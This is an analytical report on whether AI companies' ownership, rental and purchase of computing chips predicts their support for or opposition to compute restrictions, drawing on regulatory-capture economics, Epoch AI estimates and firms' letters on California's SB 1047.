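# Which AI firms have supported or opposed compute restrictions, and whether their holdings predict their positions

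## The claim that compute-rich firms favour restrictions, and how to test it

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units and similar processors, which perform many simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, where shared power, cooling and fast networks let many of them work on one model. To train a model, a developer runs it on a huge body of data and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until its output improves. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and running the finished model for users requires additional chips.

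Since 2022 the US government has limited exports of the best AI chips, and lawmakers have proposed or passed requirements for developers who train very large models. Some AI firms have supported these compute restrictions and others have opposed them. A common explanation is that firms that already have plenty of compute favour restrictions because they hold back firms that lack it.

A few firms hold most of the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so supply grows slowly and large customers who order early are supplied first. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. A data centre that can train a leading model costs billions, and its power connection can take years to arrange. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, can pay for all this and own the largest fleets, while OpenAI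 and Anthropic grew up largely on rented chips. In a remark quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless lists AI companies among the dangers of the technology, partly because they "control large datacenters".

A government can restrict compute at three points:

- **Sale.** An export control requires a licence to send listed goods abroad, or forbids it. US rules pick out the chips mainly by total processing performance, a measure of speed.
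- **Rental.** A company can use chips in another country over the internet without importing them. A rule on sales leaves that route open unless it also binds the cloud company that rents the chips out.
- **Training.** Lawmakers set a training threshold, an amount of computation such as 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), above which a developer must, for example, test its model or report on it.

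California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, applied at the third point, training. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that it covered companies that spent more than $100 million on a model and used a specified level of computing power. A sales rule falls first on the chip seller, a rental rule on the cloud company and a training rule on the developer, so a firm can support one and oppose another without contradicting itself.

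### Who makes the claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that compute-rich firms favour restrictions because they benefit from them. A rule that makes chips scarce raises the value of the chips a firm already has. A rich firm's legal department can handle a licensing requirement that a startup may not be able to afford, and a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have no way to comply. Public worry about dangerous AI provides the justification, and that worry may be sincere. If this is right, the more chips a firm owns, the more it should support restrictions.

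The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early version of this claim on a podcast in 2023. According to Confino (2023), *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, he said, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel". He meant a business that nobody can enter without large teams of lawyers, hires from government and long compliance checklists. He thought their lobbying was aimed at open-source developers as well as startups. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, one of the biggest companies, and a spokesperson for his firm declined to say which big companies he meant.

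In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to bind it. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

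Anthropic answered the charge in full a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He argued that the real danger to American leadership was filling Chinese data centres with US chips. Anthropic had itself stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies, giving up "significant short-term revenue", though the statement gave no figure. Lawfare noted that a 2026 essay by Amodei also repeatedly urges lawmakers to spare companies that are not at the frontier.

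The exemption is the strongest part of this reply. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so SB 53 applied to Anthropic but not to most of the startups Sacks had in mind. The argument about China is weaker. A purely self-interested Anthropic would also ask for a limit on chip sales to China, because it would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

By the autumn of 2026, critics on both the left and the right were making this charge. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argued from the left for regulation, but not for letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argued from the right that big business had no need to capture the rules because it had been behind them from the start. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules the company favoured could produce an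 oligopoly, according to *AI Safety or Market Control?* (Open Magazine, 2026). When the leading firms asked for an exemption from antitrust law, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Sacks, who had left office by then, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

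Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells chips to startups, was more tentative. He asked why chief executives tell governments frightening stories "to create regulations to suffocate startups". But when an interviewer asked whether the aim was regulatory capture, he said he did not know, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*.

Sacks complained about state laws, and Andreessen about compliance staff and open source. Neither mentioned who owns the chips. The claim about compute is more specific and easier to check, because it ties a firm's politics to a particular asset. Some early evidence pointed against it. Goldman found people worried in 2024 that regulation would serve a select few developers, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, while "a wide swath of Big Tech" was criticising the bill in question.

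### Three sources in economics

The general idea goes back at least to Stigler (1971), who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can seek cash from the state, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was oil import quotas, which cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. Refiners could have asked for cash instead, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner.

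The same article gives a reason not to assume that the biggest firm will prevail. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Stigler concluded that small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them.

Stigler also showed how to test such a theory by comparing the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s with the interests of the groups they affected. Farmers, who owned trucks, wanted high limits. Railways wanted low ones, especially where their hauls were short and trucks competed with them directly. The public cared about damage to roads. States with more farm trucks, longer rail hauls and better roads allowed heavier trucks, and these three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks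 and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. Stigler could compare 48 states, whereas the AI disputes involve about ten firms.

Later scholars have narrowed Stigler's thesis. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is that a rule can do real good and still reduce competition. Drug-safety testing and the 2010 bank reforms both imposed high fixed costs, which large firms bore far more easily than small ones. This effect can occur even if no large firm lobbied for the rule.

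Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when such a burden pays. They imagined one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If a rule raises the competitors' costs, they produce less, the market price rises and the dominant firm earns more on each unit, even if no competitor closes. But the rule may raise the dominant firm's costs as well. It is sure to pay if the price rise, at the firm's existing output, exceeds the increase in the firm's own average cost:

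own cost increase < rivals' cost increase ÷ [1 + ε / (εₛ × (1 − σ))]

Here ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, εₛ measures how strongly the small competitors expand when it rises, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The rivals' cost is their marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. With invented values of ε = 1, εₛ = 2 and σ = 1/2, a rule that adds $100 to the rivals' marginal cost raises the price by $50, and the dominant firm profits if its own cost rises by less than that. If its share is three quarters instead, the price rises by only $33. The firm gains less on each sale because the rivals supply less of the market.

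The third source, Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explains why groups with different motives support such rules. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, observed that two groups support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because they shut down the legal competition. Andreessen borrowed this pairing for his podcast argument, with the big AI companies as the bootleggers. Yandle's groups were separate people, but an AI company can have both motives at once, since its founders may fear the technology while its shareholders may profit from the rule. Showing that a firm gains from a restriction therefore does not show whether it is sincere, but outsiders can check whether the gain predicts the firm's position.

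### What a firm stands to gain or lose

A simple sum captures most of a firm's interest in a restriction:

net gain = change in chip price × (chips owned − chips it plans to buy) + gains from rivals' setbacks − lost sales − compliance costs

The first term is the one people most often get wrong. A firm with a large fleet can be worse off when chip prices rise if it plans to buy more chips than it owns. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a firm owns 1 million chips and plans to buy 2 million more, and that a rule raises the price by $10,000 per chip. Its fleet gains $10 billion in value, but its planned purchases cost an extra $20 billion, leaving it $10 billion worse off. Its cash loss is larger, because the gain on the fleet stays on paper unless the firm sells its chips or rents them out. Self-interest would lead this firm to support the rule only if its rivals' setbacks were worth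 more than $10 billion to it, after any lost sales and compliance costs.

Export limits can have the opposite effect. When factories cannot meet demand, chips barred from sale to China can be sold at home instead, which may lower the domestic price. If the price falls by $10,000, the same firm gains $10 billion. The effect is uncertain because the seller may instead cut production, or use the factory space for a weaker chip that it is still allowed to export. The table shows both cases for three hypothetical firms and counts rented chips as planned purchases, assuming that rents follow prices.

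| Invented firm | Chips owned | Chips it plans to buy or rent | Price rises $10,000 | Price falls $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing owner | 1 million | 2 million | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Settled owner | 3 million | 0.5 million | +$25 billion | −$25 billion |
| Renter | none | 1 million | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |

Only the settled owner has the interest that the claim attributes to compute-rich firms, and even that firm would dislike an export limit that left more chips on the domestic market. The growing owner and the renter want the same things, even though the growing owner has a million chips and the renter has none. A hyperscaler that is expanding rapidly may count as a growing owner, however large its fleet already is.

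The remaining terms matter more for some firms than for others. A chip seller loses foreign sales under an export limit and may have to accept lower prices at home. A cloud company with data centres abroad can lose customers there. Export controls can help a US developer that buys or rents its chips at home, both by lowering its chip prices and by setting back its Chinese competitors. Training thresholds barely change chip prices, so they affect firms mainly through compliance costs and rivals' setbacks. A fixed compliance cost of $10 million is 10% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $100 million and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. An exemption like the one in SB 53 removes most of the larger firm's advantage, because the smaller firm pays nothing until it grows.

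### What counts as a firm's position

Firms do not always say what they want, and the evidence comes in four grades.

1. **The firm's own public statement**: a blog post, testimony, a signed letter or a filing with a government agency. In Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, for instance, the company calls strict export controls crucial. A statement of this kind shows what the firm was willing to defend in public. It does not show how hard the firm worked for it.
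2. **Reported private lobbying.** This may come closer to what a firm really wants, but it reaches the public through journalists and rival lobbyists with purposes of their own. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, told Goldman that industry had hired "some excellent lobbyists" on the bill, without saying who wanted which amendment.
3. **A trade association's letter.** Members pay for the association and may disagree with it. The letter is weak evidence about any one of them unless that firm signed it or repeated its argument.
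4. **Silence.** A silent firm may be indifferent, may be leaving the work to its association, or may not want to annoy the government. Silence counts as no position.

The record should include a firm's public position and any conflicting lobbying described in credible reports. Each position also needs a date and a particular rule. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. Recording the company only as "supports regulation" would omit this difference, which a test needs.

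### Patterns for and against

Evidence for the claim would be that the firms owning the most chips backed restrictions more often than firms that rent them, across several disputes and in their own statements. The evidence would be stronger if firms changed sides as their holdings changed, or if large owners lobbied against exemptions for small developers, since concern for safety does not obviously require burdening firms far from the frontier.

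The claim that compute-rich firms favour restrictions would be weaker if large owners of compute opposed restrictions while renters supported them, if firms with similar chip holdings took opposite sides, or if a firm backed a rule that loses it money in every way the rule affects its finances.

Some positions are consistent with commercial self-interest but do not support the claim that compute-rich firms favour restrictions. Commercial interests may well explain why a chip seller opposes export controls or why a developer that rents its chips supports them, but a large stock of chips explains neither position. When a firm's commercial interest and its stated motive would both lead it to the same position, as with Anthropic and chip sales to China, the position is not evidence of which one is behind it.

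Ownership ties also make the claim harder to test. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so the position of a firm that rents chips may reflect the interests of the company that owns them. Because there are about ten firms and seven disputes, and the same firms appear repeatedly, one or two companies could create or hide a pattern.

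## Who owns, rents and sells AI compute

AI firms rarely publish how many chips they have. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that bases them on company accounts, analysts' reports and data on individual data centres. In April 2026 it released estimates of who owns AI chips, and in September it added estimates of how much compute the leading developers use. The two rankings differ widely. For example, OpenAI probably uses more compute than any other developer but owns almost none of it.

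Epoch's unit is the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100, the chip that dominated Nvidia's sales in 2024.

### How the estimates work

The count starts from revenue because chip makers report their income more fully than the number of chips they sell. Epoch AI's October 2024 estimate is the simplest example. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $111 billion between early 2022 and mid-2024, about $90 billion of it from AI chips and the rest from networking equipment. At roughly $30,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, that comes to about 3 million H100-equivalents. The estimate's main weakness was the price, which Epoch thought could be anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000. The total would be 4.5 million at the lower price and 2.3 million at the higher one.

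Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. To divide Nvidia's chips among buyers, Epoch AI takes each company's share from analysts and checks it against the company's capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share from about 11% to 13%, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year of rapid expansion. It put Microsoft at 21%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each and Oracle at 7–8%.

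The largest buyers also get a discount, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. If they buy a fraction h of the chips and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar buys them (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

Google and Amazon also design their own chips (TPUs and Trainium, respectively), and Epoch counts all of these chips up to the end of 2025 as belonging to the company that designed them. For Elon Musk's xAI, Epoch uses the capacity of the company's two Colossus sites near Memphis instead of sales figures.

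Epoch AI then converts the different chips into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. Peak speed doesn't account for memory or software, and Epoch AI calls the conversions approximate, though it considers them most accurate for training models.

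Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch gives each one a range. It then draws a value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The median becomes the headline estimate, and the 90% range leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of results. Two firms' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly clear, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would shift both estimates in the same direction.

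### Chips owned and chips used

Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of these came from TPUs (90% range 3.1–4.5 million). Epoch AI calculates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier version of the calculation gave about two-thirds and 60%, so the size of the share is less certain than the fact that it rose.

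Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest American owners. That figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025.

The figures for chip use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five developers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The table gives amounts in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 90% ranges where Epoch has published them.

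| Firm | Owned | Rank | Used by its AI lab | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 (4.3–5.9) | 1 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 2 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 2 | no estimate | – |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 3 | no estimate | – |
| Meta | 2.3 (1.9–2.8) | 4 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4 |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5 | no estimate | – |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 (0.81–0.87) | 6 | no estimate | – |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 7 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 5 |
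| OpenAI | almost none | – | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 1 |
| Anthropic | almost none | – | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 3 |

Both rankings are partly uncertain. Amazon and Meta own similar amounts of compute, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, may well have used more than OpenAI. Epoch is more confident that Anthropic used much less than OpenAI. But no plausible correction would make OpenAI or Anthropic, which ranked first and third in compute use, a large owner of chips in 2025.

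Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the quality of the evidence varies from lab to lab. OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same number, 1.64 million.

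Anthropic has not published a figure for its computing capacity. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to skew that number, and it fits poorly with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did in 2025. But there is some independent support for it, because one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

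To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch has to estimate how Google divides its chips. Epoch assumes that about 3.4 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents Google had acquired were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The Meta estimate depends on a similar guess, that about half of Meta's working chips serve its AI lab while the rest run the systems that select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

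The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Renting chips out and renting them in

A firm's "holdings" could mean the chips it has bought, has running, can use in its own lab or has contracted to receive. In 2025, Google had bought 5 million chips, had 3.4 million running and had 1.6 million available to its own lab. The relevant measure depends on the rule. A limit on sales affects the value of a firm's existing chips and the price of its next ones, while a training threshold affects what its lab can do with its share.

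Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all rent out compute. Google rents some of its compute to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. Microsoft also rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out again to its own customers. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, but Oracle also serves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Oracle's data centres for Chinese customers are reportedly outside China, so it would lose business under a restriction on renting chips to Chinese firms, but not under one that only covered shipping chips to China.

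Meta has had no cloud division, so it has earned nothing from renting out chips and could not pass higher chip prices on to cloud customers. In 2025 it signed deals to rent compute from Google, CoreWeave and the neocloud Nebius, and reportedly from Oracle. Together these are worth perhaps $7–8 billion a year once they are running in full. Epoch thinks Meta may begin selling some of its own capacity in 2026.

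Until May 2026, SpaceX's AI lab, xAI, appears to have had both Colossus sites to itself. SpaceX then leased Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By the end of May Anthropic was its biggest customer, Parekh (2026) reported in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia*. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October. Whether xAI counts as a firm that hoards chips for its own models therefore depends on the date.

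Nvidia fits neither ranking. It held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, but Epoch knows of no large fleet that Nvidia runs for itself, and Nvidia rents computing power for at least some of its own research. It makes its money by selling chips. It also invests in neoclouds, partly to keep a handful of hyperscalers from dominating chip purchases, so a rule that concentrated chips among fewer companies would hurt both its sales and this strategy.

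### Holdings in 2024

The fleets have grown so fast that a figure for the end of 2025 is a poor guide to what a firm had when it took a position in 2024. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch's estimates for the end of 2024, again with 90% ranges, best match disputes from the second half of that year and early 2025.

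| Firm | Owned, end of 2024 | Used by its AI lab, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.36 million (1.09–1.71 million) | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) |
| Meta | 829,000 (658,000–1.05 million) | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) |
| xAI | 167,000 (139,000–195,000) | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) |
| OpenAI | almost none | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) |
| Anthropic | almost none | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) |

Anthropic then had about as much compute as xAI and probably a little less than Meta. Its compute grew almost sixfold over the following year, while that of Meta's lab grew fourfold and xAI's threefold. Anthropic had much more compute in late 2025, when critics called it compute-rich, than in the summer of 2024, when it argued over state legislation.

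The nearest figures for Microsoft and Amazon are from mid-2024. A chart of Epoch's data by Voronoi, a data graphics website, gives Google 1.24 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft 660,000, Meta 400,000 and Amazon 290,000. These figures are not directly comparable with the later ones, because Epoch then compared chips by their 16-bit speed and now uses 8-bit speed. The chart also lists only 320,000 TPUs for Google, whereas The Decoder reported at the time that Epoch put Google's TPUs at the equivalent of 600,000 H100s or more. The order of the four owners is more useful than the exact gaps between them, and it was the same at the end of 2025 except that Meta and Amazon had changed places.

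No comparable estimates exist for the end of 2026, so for the latest disputes this report has to use the 2025 figures and what the firms have since contracted to buy.

### Planned purchases

Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

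A draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, summarised by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's. It also listed more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and sells the finished product. Epoch expects Anthropic to own these chips rather than rent them. The first orders came to $21 billion, and Broadcom's target for 2026 was one gigawatt, or roughly 600,000 TPUv7s. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, that is equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If deliveries went to plan, Anthropic would own a substantial number of chips for the first time by the end of 2026.

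OpenAI had commitments of $750 billion in September 2026, compared with Anthropic's $517 billion, according to Parekh. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that its compute bill for 2026 alone would be $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI.

Both labs therefore expect to buy or rent far more compute than they have, so a rise in chip prices is a loss for them in the earlier calculation.

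### Stakes in the two labs

Several of the companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic also own part of them. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) says these stakes are very large but don't give control, and describes them as hedges in case the investors' own AI work falls behind. Microsoft originally gave OpenAI compute in exchange for a share of its profits, and after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 it held roughly 27% of the company. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, much of it through notes that convert into shares, and Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised in return to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

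The cloud companies also earn money when customers buy access to the labs' models through them. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of such sales, about 8% of its revenue. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI favored the cloud company more. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud until April 2026 and has received none since.

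A rule that hurt Anthropic would also hurt Google as a shareholder in Anthropic, as a company that rents compute to it, and perhaps as the designer of the chips Anthropic is buying. But DeepMind would gain from a weaker competitor. Amazon's position is less mixed, since its own AI models are further behind and Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for its Trainium chips.

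## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and it set off the first major American dispute over a training threshold. The bill also placed a few duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters, so it affected some compute owners both as developers and as cluster providers. Most of the big AI firms wrote to California lawmakers about the bill, so their positions are unusually easy to establish.

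### What the bill required, and of whom

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered" model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices.

SB 1047's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, were close together in 2024. An H100 chip performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. If rents fell below about $1.40, the same training run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer apply to it. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill in June, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold,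 so the bill did not yet cover any developer.

A second rule applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, became the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties.

Most of the duties fell on developers. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety and security protocol that described its tests. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents to the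 state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 1047 would have placed fewer duties on operators of computing clusters than on developers. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of closely networked machines with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. When a customer used enough of a cluster to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines.

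The penalties for developers were much larger than those for cluster operators. A developer whose violation caused harm, or an imminent risk to public safety, could owe 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a later violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million, before any damages. A cluster operator faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a cap of $10 million on related violations. At $30,000 per chip, the smallest cluster the bill covered would have cost about $1.5 billion.

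Google therefore had to consider both sets of duties, while Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had to consider only the first. However, the companies that rented chips to OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to keep records on them.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener rewrote much of the bill in mid-August, after months of complaints. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false safety statements. They also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, and gave its power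 to update the compute thresholds to an existing state agency. They added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could change.

SB 1047 kept the requirement that compute owners identify their customers but dropped a rule on pricing. The June version had required cluster operators to publish a uniform price schedule, so that two customers buying the same quantity would pay the same price, and had required developers to do the same for access to their models. This was the part of the bill that most directly threatened the advantages of compute-rich firms. A startup that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had no cloud company among its investors might have gained from seeing the prices. According to Calvin, both startups and larger companies had warned about unintended consequences, so the deletion was not simply a favour to the larger companies, though they had more to lose from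 the rule.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2024) had asked for that deletion on July 23, in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee headed "support if amended". It promised to support the bill only if lawmakers accepted all of its changes. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred, arguing that companies were still learning how to test for catastrophic risks and that a new agency could easily require the wrong things. It proposed that the state make developers publish safety plans but let them decide the contents. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it.

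Two of the requests are hard to reconcile with a plan to burden smaller rivals. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. It also wanted to set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, to keep the duties on "larger, better resourced companies". A third request, to drop the customer-identification rule, would have relieved Anthropic's cloud suppliers of that duty. Anthropic said the rule duplicated federal requirements, although the Commerce Department had only proposed its version at that point.

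The August amendments met some of these requests but left out others, including the one on customer identification. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had wanted. It believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. In the letter, which Dario Amodei signed, Anthropic called the compliance burden feasible "for companies like ours" and noted that the bill would largely exempt smaller players. It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Lansing's later summary, that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, fits the July letter better than this one.

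OpenAI (2024) sent a letter opposing the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that biological, nuclear and similar risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI supported the bill's aim of safe development and had endorsed several bills in Congress, including one to give the federal AI Safety Institute a legal basis. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board, but not to the tests, the audits or the compute threshold.

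Both companies rented almost all of their chips and sold access to closed models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had nearly twice as much compute as the other company at the end of 2024. If having more compute made firms favour the bill, OpenAI should have been more supportive.

### The large owners and Elon Musk

In a June letter to Wiener, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained that the bill would hold developers to standards nobody had yet written and would ask too much of companies that release open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, in a letter quoted by The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The same article lists Microsoft among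 the opponents and mentions its lengthy letter to lawmakers, but doesn't quote it. There is less evidence about Amazon's position. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that wanted a stronger bill, complained of "rare intense pushback from Google and Amazon themselves", which it said usually left such work to trade groups.

Trade groups also opposed the bill. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto in a letter whose signatories included TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The groups called the customer-identification rule "industry-killing" and warned that customers would leave American cloud providers to protect their privacy. This was the compute owners' own complaint. It sounds overstated given a $50,000 fine, but losing foreign customers would have cost far more than the fine, though the letter gave no evidence that any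 planned to leave.

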